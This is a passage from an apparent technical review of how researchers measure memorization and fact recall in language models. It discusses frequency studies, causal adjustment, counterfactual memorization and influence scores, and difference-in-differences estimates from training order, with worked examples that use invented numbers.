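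The labelled Wikipedia corpus of Gottesman and colleagues allows more accurate counts. They trained 12 models on it, with up to 1 billion weights, and tested them on PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying fame. The number of passages that mention both subject and answer tracked accuracy better than the number that mention either one alone. It also tracked accuracy better than views of the subject's Wikipedia page, a common measure of fame. If fame fully explained the relationship between frequency and accuracy, we would expect page views to do at least as well as passage counts. But page views measure fame only roughly, so this result doesn't rule out fame as a confounder.

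Gottesman and colleagues found that their 1-billion-parameter model sometimes forgot facts that appeared often and learned facts that appeared rarely. They tested it every 20,000 steps and grouped facts by how often they had appeared since the previous test. The model forgot 5.2% of the facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times and newly learned 8% of those that had appeared only one to ten times.

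How the text names people and places may explain part of this. Among facts that came up more than 1,000 times, those the model answered correctly had a larger share of passages that named both the subject and the answer explicitly, instead of writing "he" or "the 47th president". If explicit naming helps, a count that treats all passages alike will overstate how much a model could have learned from some of them. Gottesman and colleagues did not test this by rewriting passages, but they suggest doing so as a next step.

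They also found that frequency affects how easily a false statement in the prompt changes a model's answer. They put a statement such as "The capital of France is Rome" in the prompt and asked for the capital of France. The model was less likely to answer "Rome" if France and Paris had often appeared together in training. It was also less likely to do so if France and Rome had often appeared together, presumably because it had already learned some other relation between them.

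### Inserting facts that nobody could know

All of the counts above come from text that people wrote for their own reasons. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) instead chose which facts to add to the training data and when. They had GPT-4 write descriptions of fictional things, such as a government of Mars, and inserted them partway through the pretraining of OLMo models. Because the facts were made up, the models couldn't have learned them elsewhere, and fame could not affect the results.

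They inserted some descriptions once and others ten times, 100 steps apart, with the repeats either identical or paraphrased. After each step, they measured the log probability the model gave to a short phrase at the end of a test sentence. The test sentence could be an exact sentence from the description, a paraphrase of one, or a new sentence that required combining several sentences from the description.

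The log probability jumped each time the model trained on a description and then declined until the next time. The jump was largest for exact sentences and smallest for sentences that required combining information. To measure the decline, Chang and colleagues calculated the share of the improvement that was left *t* steps after the last peak:

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell_{\text{peak}+t} - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}$$

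Here ℓ is the log probability of the phrase, and "before" refers to the moment before the model first trained on the description. If the log probability starts at −8, peaks at −6 and falls back to −7, then half of the improvement is left. Forgetting slowed down over time in a regular way:

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log\left(\frac{t_2}{t_1}\right)$$

The model forgets about as much between 100 and 200 steps after the peak as it does between 1,000 and 2,000. The constant *a*, which is larger when forgetting is faster, was usually larger for identical copies than for paraphrases. Identical copies produced bigger jumps, but the model forgot them faster, so both groups were at a similar level after 2,000 steps.

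From this, Chang and colleagues derived the idea of a learnability threshold. If a fact comes up again before the model has lost everything it gained from the last exposure, the gains accumulate until the model gives the right answer. If the gap is longer than that, each exposure starts from nothing, and the model never learns the fact however long training continues.

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the gain from seeing a fact disappears after 10 billion tokens. In a corpus of 3 trillion tokens, a fact that appears in 100 evenly spread documents comes up every 30 billion tokens, so the model doesn't learn it. A fact that appears in 10,000 documents comes up every 300 million tokens, so the model learns it. Doubling the corpus with more of the same kind of text would double both counts but leave both intervals unchanged.

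This would explain why Kandpal and colleagues found such low accuracy on rare facts. It also suggests that the number of documents per trillion tokens is more informative than the total number. For example, Gottesman and colleagues' 20,000 steps cover only about 650 million tokens, so even a rare fact that came up once in that time appeared at a rate equivalent to about 4,600 mentions in 3 trillion tokens. Learning such a fact is therefore compatible with a threshold.

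The threshold is still a hypothesis. Chang and colleagues extrapolated it from how fast the model forgot a limited set of inserted descriptions, and they warn that it probably varies with the type of fact and with how many related facts the corpus contains. It also depends on training settings. When they cut the number of sequences per training step from 2,048 to 128, the model forgot faster, which would shorten the longest gap it could tolerate. They also measured increases in log probability, which may be too small to change the model's answer.

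### Estimating the effect without retraining

Few researchers can afford to retrain a model each time they want to test the effect of a frequency. Elazar and colleagues tried to estimate such effects from a finished model and its training corpus. They studied the three shortcuts described earlier: repeating an exact sentence, giving the most common answer for a phrase such as "was born in", and giving the answer that appears most often with the subject.

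Their diagram is a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. Facts about the world influence which names appear together. Those names and the available ways of wording a relation determine which sentences exist. The sentences make up the dataset, which shapes the model. The model and the wording of the prompt together produce the prediction. A missing arrow is also an assumption, because it means that one variable does not directly influence another.

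The graph shows which variables researchers must hold fixed. If fame influences both how often two names appear together and whether the model gets the answer right, it connects frequency to the answer by a route that doesn't run through any effect of frequency, called a back-door path. The adjustment formula given earlier removes this influence if the chosen variables block every such path. For the third shortcut, for example, Elazar and colleagues used the graph to determine that they had to hold fixed the number of sentences in which the subject and the candidate answer appear together. They sorted these numbers into five ranges, from at most 1 to over 1,000.

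In the training text, for example, the web browser Safari appeared in 269 sentences with Apple and in 256 with Google. Both counts fall in the same range, but Apple appears with Safari most often of any company, and Google comes second. If ranking first matters apart from the count, models should predict the first-ranked member more often than the second across many such pairs.

Apple is also the correct answer to "Safari is a product of ___", so a model could predict it by recalling the fact. Elazar and colleagues therefore wrote 194 extra prompts that call for the same type of answer but express a different relation, such as "Safari was sold to ___". A model that relies only on the subject would predict Apple again. The model instead predicted Boeing, which is wrong but shows that the wording affected the answer. For "Paris is not the capital of ___", however, the model predicted France.

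The table shows the estimated effects in percentage points. An effect of 18.5 in the last column means that being the most common companion of a subject makes an answer 18.5 points more likely to be the model's prediction.

| Models | Exact sentence in the corpus | Most common answer for the phrase | Most common answer for the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 4.1 | 9.3 | 19.8 |
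| 25 retrained copies of BERT-base (average) | 3.7 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| ALBERT (four sizes) | 4.2 to 6.3 | 3.1 to 8.2 | 14.0 to 16.5 |
| RoBERTa-base (retrained) | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |

The 25 copies of BERT-base differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. The effects were similar across all 25, so the results don't come from one unusual training run. RoBERTa was trained on the same text but showed a much weaker effect for the subject and a stronger one for the phrase. A researcher therefore can't predict from the frequencies in a corpus how strongly a model will rely on them.

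To check the method, Elazar and colleagues applied it to an imaginary model that always gives the right answer. Its effect in the last column would be only 0.2, so knowing the facts isn't enough to produce the large numbers in the table. Models with random weights should show no effects. Most showed none, but in the middle column their effects ranged from −3.5 to 3.6. The smallest ALBERT effect in that column, 3.1, may therefore be noise.

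The averages combine relations with very different effects. In the 25 copies of BERT-base, the effect of the most common companion was about 58 points for capitals and only 2 for places of birth. These models may not have relied on Obama's association with Chicago when asked where he was born, even though this example motivated the work. Elazar and colleagues suggest that such low effects may occur because the models didn't retain many of the facts.

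### An invented example of adjustment

How much difference can a confounder make? Suppose a researcher has 1,000 cases in which the subject and the answer appear together often and 1,000 in which they rarely do. In the first group, 80% of the subjects are popular. In the second group, only 10% are. The researcher records how often the model's answer matches the one in the corpus:

| | Often together | Rarely together |
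|---|---|---|
| Popular subjects | 90% of 800 cases | 60% of 100 cases |
| Obscure subjects | 40% of 200 cases | 10% of 900 cases |

The overall match rate for names that often appear together is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. For names that rarely do, it is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%. The raw gap is 65 percentage points.

But within each row, frequency makes a difference of only 30 points. The rest of the raw gap arises because the first group contains many more popular subjects, and the model does better on popular subjects anyway. To adjust for this, the researcher gives both columns the same mix of subjects. Across all 2,000 cases, 45% of the subjects are popular, so the adjusted match rates are:

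$$0.45 \times 90\% + 0.55 \times 40\% = 62.5\%$$

$$0.45 \times 60\% + 0.55 \times 10\% = 32.5\%$$

The adjusted gap is 30 points, less than half of the raw one.

The 30 points are the effect of frequency only if popularity is the sole confounder. If the names that often appear together also tend to involve answers that are easy to guess, some of the 30 points come from guessing, and the table can't be used to detect this. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that their own estimates similarly assume they observed every variable affecting both cause and outcome, and that nobody can test this assumption with the data. It is possible to calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn a result, but they left this to future work.

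The method also needs some cases in every cell. The example has 200 obscure subjects whose names often appear together with the answer. The real web may have hardly any obscure people with 10,000 documents linking them to their birthplace, since someone with that many is no longer obscure. Without such people, the researcher has to assume a figure in place of the 40%.

### Comparing probabilities with phrase counts

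The studies described so far mostly measured whether the model gives the right answer. Wang and colleagues instead used the probability that the model assigns to that answer. To measure distributional memorization, they needed to predict what the model's probabilities would be if they simply followed the corpus.

An ordinary phrase count isn't suitable for this, because the words of a question and its answer are often far apart in a document. Wang and colleagues therefore built what they call a task-gram language model. It works as follows:

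1. Take a set of questions with their correct answers and cut both into short phrases of a fixed number of words. For trivia questions, the whole answer counts as one phrase.
2. Pair each phrase from the question with each phrase from the answer. Keep the pairs whose meanings are similar according to a separate program that turns text into vectors.
3. Count the documents in the Pile that contain both phrases of a pair.
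4. Divide this by the count for the question phrase alone.

In symbols, for a question phrase *x* and an answer phrase *y*:

$$P_{\text{corpus}}(y \mid x) = \frac{C(x, y)}{C(x)}$$

If 50,000 documents contained "the poet Dante" and 20,000 of those also contained "Florence" (invented counts), the result would be 0.4. Wang and colleagues then found the probability the language model gives to "Florence" when prompted with the question. They calculated the rank correlation between the two probabilities across all pairs.

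On TriviaQA, which consists of trivia questions, the correlation was above 0.35 in the best setting and rose with model size. On MMLU, which consists of exam questions, the correlation was generally higher for knowledge questions than for reasoning questions, but it fell for both as models got larger, even though larger models did better. Translation showed no significant correlation, and larger models produced more pairs of phrases that never occurred together in the Pile.

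Trivia questions probably show the strongest effect because a model can rarely work out the answers. Part of the difference may also come from the measurement. A trivia answer is a short name that appears in many documents, so its count is fairly reliable. Counts are less reliable for the steps of a mathematics solution, because two documents can contain the same step without sharing any phrases.

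Wang and colleagues also tried to use their finding to improve accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite the prompt's instructions using phrases that were either more or less common in the training corpus. The largest Pythia model answered 28.7% of the trivia questions correctly with the more common phrasing and 23.2% with the less common phrasing. OLMo-7B answered 36.4% and 29.8% correctly. On school mathematics problems, the less common phrasing did better, but the differences were small (3.1% against 2.5% for OLMo-7B). They report only one prompt of each kind per task, so something about the wording other than how common it was could have caused the differences.

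### Why a correlation with counts does not prove recall

Even for trivia, a rank correlation of 0.35 is modest. Squaring it suggests that the corpus counts account for about 12% of the variation in the ranking of the model's probabilities. The rest could come from anything else, including mentions of a fact that the counts miss because a document words it differently.

The 12% may not reflect recall either. "United States" appears in so many documents that it will have a high count with almost any question phrase, and a language model is likely to give it a fairly high probability whenever a question asks for a country. The two rankings would then partly agree even if the model had learned no link between that question and that answer. Counting the answer on its own, as Kandpal and colleagues did, would help show how much of the agreement arises this way.

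A low correlation is evidence of generalization only if the model also does the task well, because a model with random weights would have a correlation of about zero without having generalized anything. Wang and colleagues treat generalization as the opposite of distributional memorization, so they interpret any lower correlation as more generalization. That interpretation is reasonable for their translation results, where accuracy improved with model size, but not for their results on mathematics problems that the models could rarely solve.

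A low correlation doesn't rule out memorization of particular items. If a model had memorized the full solutions to 20 problems in a test of 1,000, those 20 would barely change the correlation across the whole test. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by checking that the test sets shared no runs of 8 or 14 words with the Pile, but this check would miss a paraphrased solution.

All of the work on frequency has the same limitation, because its findings describe groups of facts and don't explain single answers. Suppose a model correctly names a poet's birthplace, and the poet and the town appear together in five documents. The studies above suggest that the model would usually fail on such questions, but they don't show whether it recalled one of the five documents, learned the fact from text in another language, or guessed from the poet's name.

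## Measuring counterfactual memorization by training with and without a document

Counterfactual memorization compares models trained with and without a particular text. The idea comes from image-classifier research that began with the question of why models memorize at all.

### Why an accurate model may have to memorize

Image classifiers often match the labels of 95% to 100% of their training images but only 50% to 80% of new ones. To do so, they must reproduce even the wrong labels that human labellers gave some training images, which nothing else in the data would lead them to predict. The standard theory treats this as overfitting, which a good training method should prevent. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that memorizing labels can be necessary for high accuracy on new images.

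He treats a class such as "bird" as a mixture of many subpopulations, for example different species photographed from different angles. The distribution is long-tailed, meaning that a few subpopulations are common and many are rare. Some will therefore appear exactly once in a dataset of *n* images. If such a subpopulation makes up about 1/*n* of all images, more of its members will probably turn up later, and memorizing the label of the single example will help with them. If the example is an outlier that will hardly ever recur, memorizing it brings almost no benefit. A single example isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, so the learner has to memorize both kinds to avoid missing the useful ones.

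Feldman calculates how much worse a learner does if it doesn't fit training examples that are the only ones of their kind. The calculation uses 50,000 samples drawn from 50,000 kinds of item, where the nth most common kind is 1/n as frequent as the most common. About 17% of the samples are the only ones of their kind. With ten equally common labels, the best possible learner has an error rate of about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit these single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

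He also gave what he believed was the first formal definition of memorizing a label. For a training example with input *x* and label *y*:

$$\text{mem}(x) = P(\text{model predicts } y \mid \text{trained with } x) - P(\text{model predicts } y \mid \text{trained without } x)$$

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the random starting weights. The average of this score over all examples and possible datasets equals the expected gap between accuracy on training data and on new data. If a classifier gets 100% of its training images and 75% of new images right, the average score is about 0.25.

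In this theory, memorization helps generalization, because memorizing one example lets the model handle new members of the same subpopulation. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorized rare examples can also help a model deal with new combinations of them. But Feldman's argument assumes that a learner can't do well on a subpopulation until it has seen a member. That is reasonable for the birthplaces of obscure poets but less so for arithmetic, where one method works for endless sums the model has never seen.

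### Testing the theory on images

Applying the definition directly would mean retraining many times for every example. Scoring 50,000 images with a standard deviation of 0.1 would take about 5 million training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained each model on a random 70% of the images. Each image was in the training data of about 70% of the models and missing from the rest, so the same models could be used to score every image. They trained 2,000 models for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 4,000 for CIFAR-100, a collection of small images.

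On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of randomly chosen images lowered it by about 2.6. So the memorized images contributed more to accuracy on new images than typical ones did.

They also looked for individual training images that affected individual test images. On CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 such pairs. These involved 888 test images, most of which depended strongly on only one training image. When they retrained without the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72% to 45%. This accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy.

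This fits the theory well, though some of the effect comes from flaws in the datasets. The strongest influences almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together, so the test images in those pairs were not really new. But more than 80% of the influences were weaker, and most of these involved images that looked very similar without coming from the same set of photographs.

### From labels to documents

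Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted the definition to text. A document has no label, so they replaced the probability of the right label with a measure *M* of how well a model predicts the document:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big]$$

Here *S* is a random subset of the training documents, and *A*(*S*) is the model that results from training on it. The first term is the average performance on document *x* of models trained on subsets that contain it, and the second is the average for subsets that don't. For *M*, they used per-token accuracy, the share of the document's tokens for which the model's most probable next token is the correct one. They estimated the score as follows:

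1. Pick a random 25% of the documents and train a model on them from scratch. Do this 400 times.
2. For each document, divide the models into those that trained on it (about 100) and those that didn't (about 300).
3. Have every model predict each token of the document from the correct preceding tokens, and record its accuracy.
4. Subtract the average accuracy of the second group from that of the first.

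They applied this procedure to three datasets: RealNews (news articles), C4 and Wiki40B:en (English Wikipedia). They used about the first 2.1 million documents from each. Each model had about 112 million weights and trained on its subset for 60 epochs, or 60 passes.

Comparing two models whose training data differed by only one document would not have been enough, because random differences between training runs are large compared with the effect of one document. Two separate sets of 96 models already produced very similar rankings of the documents, which suggests that 400 models were enough.

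On RealNews, the average accuracy was 47.6% on training documents and 31.1% on held-out documents. Feldman's relationship between memorization and this gap implies an average memorization score of roughly 0.165. The individual scores fit this estimate. At some point in training, 99.5% of the documents scored above 0.1, but only 15% scored above 0.2. Training on a document therefore improved the models' predictions of it moderately in most cases and much more in a minority.

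### Which texts score high and which score low

Unusual text scored highest, such as passages in capital letters, tables, lists and pages that mix languages. An American Jewish Congress announcement written entirely in capitals scored 0.65, and a recipe for pork and noodle soup scored 0.58. News reports of specific events came next, such as one about a Texas student whose school withdrew his suspension, which scored 0.28.

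Templated text scored low. RealNews contains many pages announcing new stock options, which are identical except for the company, dates and prices. Two of these scored about 0.036. A model trained without one company's page has still seen the same sentences about many other companies, so it predicts the page almost as well as a model trained with it. In the Wikipedia data, articles describing a place as "an unincorporated community" in Virginia scored low for the same reason.

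Zhang and colleagues also found that memorization was highest for documents of intermediate difficulty, which they measured by adding the average accuracy of models trained with a document to that of models trained without it. Training on an easy document can't add much accuracy because models already predict it well without that training, while the hardest documents are predicted badly even by models trained on them.

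The peak partly follows from the arithmetic. Accuracies lie between 0 and 1, so if the two add up to *s*, their difference can't exceed either *s* or 2 − *s*. An easy document with a sum of 1.8 can score at most 0.2, and so can a hard one with a sum of 0.2. Only a document with a sum of 1 could score 1. The peak is therefore weak evidence that documents of medium difficulty are special in any other way.

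Averaging over all tokens also hides short memorized passages. Suppose that training on a 1,000-token page raises accuracy from 20% to 100% on a ten-token phone number and changes nothing else. The page's score is only 0.008, although the model has memorized the number. Someone who wants to measure memorization of one fact should calculate *M* on only the tokens that state it, which the definition allows because *M* can be any measure of performance.

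### What happens when there are ten copies

Suppose a text appears ten times in the dataset, and each copy has a 25% chance of being in a model's training subset. To score one copy, we compare the models that trained on it with those that didn't. But a model that missed this copy had nine other chances to train on the text. The probability that it trained on at least one of the others is:

$$1 - 0.75^9 \approx 0.92$$

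So about 92% of the models in the "without" group did train on the text. Suppose a model correctly predicts all of the text's tokens if it trained on any copy, and 30% of them if it didn't. The average accuracy of the "without" group is then about 0.925 × 100% + 0.075 × 30% ≈ 95%. The copy's score is about 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, even though every model that trained on the text memorized it completely. If the text had appeared only once, its score would have been 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

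The real data shows the same pattern. Among the roughly 38,000 RealNews documents with at least one near-duplicate, the correlation between a document's score and its number of near-duplicates was −0.39. By contrast, measures based on whether a model reproduces a text usually show higher memorization for text that appears more often. Zhang and colleagues regard the low scores for repeated text as an advantage, because they wanted to find rare information and filter out common knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is a city in France.

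Near-duplicates in the training data can make counterfactual memorization a misleading measure of how easily a model reproduces a text. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, tested their effect with 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo 1.3B, each trained further on a random half of a small set of questions and answers. The set had 1,000 unique records and 100 groups of five near-duplicates, most of them with one random token of the answer replaced. Including a record lowered the model's loss on it by an average of 1.41 if it was unique, but by only 0.50 if it had near-duplicates. Yet when prompted with the question, the models came much closer to reproducing the answers that had near-duplicates. The average similarity between the model's output and the training answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.36 for these records and 0.07 for unique ones.

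Each subset contained half of the records, so about 94% of the models that had not trained on a given near-duplicate had trained on another from its group. The score still fell only to about a third, perhaps because the replaced tokens were random and models could not learn them from the other versions.

### Why a low score does not show generalization

A document can also have a low score because other documents state the same fact in different words. Such paraphrases matter more than exact copies for telling memorization from generalization. The table uses invented numbers to show the percentage of models that answer a question correctly.

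| Question about | Trained with the document | Trained without it | Trained without any text that gives the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An address found on one page | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Dante's birthplace | 99% | 99% | 15% |
| A sum the model can work out | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| A fact the model hasn't learned | 5% | 5% | 4% |

The document's score, the difference between the first two columns, is 0.9 for the address and 0 for everything else. The low accuracy in the last row shows that the model didn't learn the fact. Only the last column distinguishes Dante's birthplace, which the model recalls, from the sum, which it works out.

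A high score is easier to interpret than a low one. If models reliably give an answer when they train on a document and almost never give it otherwise, they depend on that document for it. A low score means only that the document made little difference given the rest of the data.

*Memorisation Cartography* (Dankers, Titov and Hupkes, 2023) used counterfactual memorization to place 5 million translation examples on a map from memorization to generalization. Here too, a model that translates an example well without training on it may not be generalizing, because it may have learned the translation from another example containing the same phrase.

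### Removing the whole group

The obvious remedy is to leave out every document that gives the answer, as Kandpal and colleagues did for trivia questions when they retrained on C4. The score then compares models trained on all of those documents with models trained on none of them. In the example with ten copies, the score would rise back to 0.7.

For small groups, researchers could do this with models they have already trained. If each model trains on a random 25% of the data, the probability that it misses all ten copies of a text is 0.75^10, or about 5.6%. Among 400 models, we would expect about 23 to miss them all, which is enough for a rough comparison. With 20 copies we would expect only one, and with 50, almost certainly none. For a fact like Dante's birthplace, researchers would have to deliberately remove the documents that state it and train new models.

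They would also have to decide which documents belong to the group. Removing exact copies is not enough. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) searched the Pile for slightly altered versions of repeated sequences. Of the sequences that appeared 32 times, 10% also had more than 32 altered versions. The true numbers are probably higher, since the search only covered sequences that themselves had exact duplicates.

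Standard tools for removing duplicates miss many near-duplicates. Zhang and colleagues found about the same distribution of memorization scores in C4 as in a version from which other researchers had removed near-duplicates. That removal had taken out only about 3% of the documents and left in, for example, a series of placeholder pages for former school pupils that differed only in the names of the pupil and the school.

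Defining the group too broadly can make models that work out an answer appear to recall it. If models still answer 7 to the MATH-500 problem about 2^24 after researchers remove every copy and paraphrase of it, they probably have a method for solving it. But if researchers also remove every page about perfect powers and divisors, the models may fail because they never learned the method, and the drop in accuracy would look like evidence of recall. To separate recall from method, the group should include texts that give the answer to this problem but not texts that only teach how to solve such problems. Many pages do both, such as a textbook chapter that uses the problem as its worked example. For those pages, it may be better to remove only the passage containing the problem.

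An artificial language avoids the difficulty because researchers know exactly what is in the data. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, generated strings of symbols from a fixed set of rules, some of which applied more often than others. For each of three strings with different frequencies, they trained Mistral-7B on a dataset containing all copies of the string and, separately, on the same dataset with every copy removed.

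The model memorized the most frequent string first, after 6 epochs, and the rarest last, after 12, according to a simple test of whether it predicts a string well. The counterfactual comparison gave the reverse order. Frequent strings use rules that also generate many other strings, so the model could predict them fairly well even if it had never trained on them. There were no other copies of the strings to explain this result, so a small difference between the models does suggest here that the model learned general rules.

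### Choosing when to compare the models

Ghosh and colleagues also question the usual comparison of models after the same number of epochs. A model trained without a string first gets better at predicting it because it is learning the language, then gets worse because it is overfitting to the strings it does train on. The gap between this model and one trained with the string can therefore grow even if the model trained with the string hasn't improved.

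They propose comparing the model that trained on the string with the best result that the other model achieved at any epoch. They call this contextual memorization:

$$\text{mem}_{\text{ctx}} = \frac{L_{\text{without}}^{\text{best}} - L_{\text{with}}}{L_{\text{without}}^{\text{best}}}$$

*L* is the loss on the string, and a negative result counts as zero. Suppose the loss is 0.5 with the string and 2.0 without it at the same epoch, and the lowest loss without it was 1.2. The counterfactual score on the same scale is (2.0 − 0.5)/2.0 = 0.75, while the contextual score is (1.2 − 0.5)/1.2 ≈ 0.58. The contextual score can never exceed the counterfactual score.

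This probably matters for the scores of Zhang and colleagues, who trained their models until epoch 60, though overfitting began at around epoch 5. By epoch 60, the models that had not seen a document were likely worse at predicting it than they had been earlier. Some of each score may reflect this decline rather than anything learned from the document. Zhang and colleagues found that memorization grew steadily with the number of epochs, as we would expect from either cause.

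Even under the stricter measure, the models had already memorized some training strings by the time they were best at predicting new ones. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that some memorization is unavoidable when a model learns a language as well as it can. Their conclusion resembles Feldman's about classifiers, but it comes from experiments and concerns models that generate text.

### Counterfactual influence

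The same trained models can show how one document affects the prediction of another. The counterfactual influence of a training document *x* on a text *x′* is:

$$\text{infl}(x \Rightarrow x') = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S), x')\big]$$

Influence differs from counterfactual memorization only in the text on which the models are tested. Counterfactual memorization is a document's influence on itself. To study an answer, one could let the test text *x′* be the question with its answer and look for the training documents that most improve the prediction.

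For most held-out documents, Zhang and colleagues found that no single training document had much influence. A few held-out documents depended strongly on one or a few training documents. The pairs with the highest influence were almost identical:

- One pair, with an influence of 0.38, was a report about Israeli archaeologists that appeared under two web addresses differing only in "http" and "https".
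- Two copies of an Associated Press story about Pope Benedict XVI on different websites had an influence of 0.12.
- Two differently worded reports of the same ice hockey game had an influence of 0.07.
- Two reports of a turkey recall, one much more detailed than the other, had an influence of 0.04.

Below 0.02, they saw no relationship between the documents in a pair. Such small values are probably noise, since they compared each held-out document with about 2 million training documents.

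Documents with low memorization scores had little influence on anything else. But documents with the highest scores, above 0.4, also tended to have less influence than those just below. Many of these highest-scoring documents were badly formatted text that a model could learn only by memorizing and that didn't help it predict anything else. A document with useful rare information could also appear to have no influence if none of the held-out documents were about the same thing.

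They then measured influence on 24,576 texts written by Grover-Mega, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on RealNews. The highest influences were about half as large as for held-out documents. One likely reason is that Grover had trained on all of RealNews, while their analysis covered only the first 2 million or so documents. The results are only indirect evidence about Grover, because the influence scores describe how well the 112-million-weight models predicted its texts. Finding out which documents led Grover to write them would require retraining it.

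Duplicates lower measured influence, just as they lower measured counterfactual memorization. Templated pages had little influence on each other because many similar pages shared the effect. If 10,000 documents state where Dante was born, each one's influence on the model's answer will be close to zero.

However, influence can reveal small groups of near-duplicates. Meeus and colleagues calculated the influence of every record on every other. For unique records, the largest influence was on average 9.1 times the second largest. For records with near-duplicates, the ratio was only 1.3 because several versions had similar effects. In one example, the five largest influences on a record came from the record itself and its four near-duplicates. A researcher could use a list like this to decide which documents to remove together, but it would omit documents whose individual effects are too small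 to distinguish from noise.

### What carries over to larger models

Zhang and colleagues trained 1,200 models. Doing the same for a frontier model would take far too much computation. Even with one pass through the data, training 400 models, each on a quarter of the corpus, would take about as much as 100 full pretraining runs. Leaving out one text at a time takes no less computation. Tiwari and colleagues needed 50 extra training runs per random seed to do this for 50 sequences with a model of 124 million weights. Some estimators need fewer runs. One uses a single pair of models trained on complementary halves of the data, which according to *TRAP* gives an unbiased but noisy estimate.

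Hayes and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind so far, to study membership inference. They trained over 4,000 models, each with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on random halves of datasets of up to 100 million documents. They did not report counterfactual memorization, but the success of their attack shows how detectable the difference is between models trained with and without a document.

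The number of epochs made a large difference to the attack's success. Two models with 44 million weights processed the same number of tokens, one by going once through the whole dataset and the other by going twice through half of it. The attack's AUC was 0.620 for the first and 0.744 for the second, where 0.5 is chance. Large models commonly go through most of their pretraining data only once, so the scores from 60 epochs probably greatly overstate how much a frontier model memorizes from a document that appears once. They may be a better guide to how much it memorizes from text that appears dozens of times across the web.

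The effect of model size is less clear. When each model trained once on an amount of data proportional to its size, the AUC was 0.699 for 85 million weights, 0.547 for 489 million, 0.654 for 604 million and 0.553 for about 1 billion. The AUC follows no trend that one could safely extend to a model hundreds of times larger.

Larger models may also learn different things from a document. In the small models, documents with a strong influence on one another nearly always shared long stretches of text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that more capable models would show strong influence between documents that state the same thing in different words. If so, the influence on an answer would be split among paraphrases even more than it is in small models, and each document would score even lower.

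## Estimating the effect of training text with fewer training runs

Only small models are cheap enough to train hundreds of times with and without a text. For larger models, researchers use methods that each rely on an assumption in place of the missing training runs. They can compare text a model has already been trained on with text it hasn't, insert text into the training data of one or two models, or approximate a document's effect from a trained model's weights.

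### Comparing text before and after the model reads it

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that a model reads its pretraining data in batches to estimate counterfactual memorization from a single training run. It applies difference-in-differences, a method from economics that is used, for example, to estimate the effect of a new law by comparing a region that adopted it with one that didn't.

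The method measures how much a model improves on a batch after training on it, and compares this with how much the model improves over the same period on held-out text, which it never trains on. The table shows invented values for the average log probability per token.

| | Before training on the batch | After training on the batch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The batch | −2.50 | −2.38 | +0.12 |
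| Held-out text | −2.47 | −2.42 | +0.05 |

The model would probably have improved by about 0.05 on the batch anyway, because it was getting better at predicting text in general. The remaining 0.07 is the estimated effect of training on the batch. Comparing only the two "after" values would give 0.04, which is too low because the batch was slightly harder than the held-out text to begin with.

This calculation assumes parallel trends, which means that without training on the batch, the model's predictions of it would have improved as much as its predictions of the held-out text. One set can still be harder to predict than the other. But if the batch were mostly code and the held-out text mostly news, and the model were still learning code faster than news, the estimate would be wrong. Shuffling the data makes this unlikely because every batch is then a random sample. The method also assumes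 that training on a batch has no effect before it happens, which is hard to doubt.

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion weights. They treated each 1,000 consecutive batches as one group, because the public checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart, and sampled about 100 sequences from each group. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) reproduces their plot for one group that Pythia 6.9B was trained on at around step 60,000. The estimate stays near zero until then, as it should if the trends are parallel. It then jumps to about 0.06 and settles at 0.015 to 0.02, so between a quarter and a third of the initial gain remains.

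The immediate effect was largest early in training, when the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, was high. But at the end of the first pass through the data, the model had memorized the most recent groups best. Lesci and colleagues suggest that large adjustments overwrite earlier learning, while the small ones near the end leave more of it intact. Larger models kept more, and the smallest kept nothing measurable. The pattern over time was similar enough across sizes that the 410-million-weight model's results predicted those of the 12-billion-weight model.

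For many groups, the effect at the end of the first pass was not statistically significant, but with about 100 sequences per group, the method could easily miss a small effect.

The estimates are also averages over a group of sequences, so they can't establish whether the model memorized a particular document. An average gain of 0.07 could mean that the model improved by 0.07 on every sequence, or by 7 on one in a hundred and not at all on the rest. One advantage over retraining hundreds of models is that the method describes the model researchers have rather than the average model of that type.

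### The trace of training order in a finished model

If models retain recent text better, a finished model should give slightly higher probabilities to text from late in training. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* to give developers a way to prove that someone else's model derives from theirs. They calculated the rank correlation between each training sequence's position in the training order and its log probability under the model.

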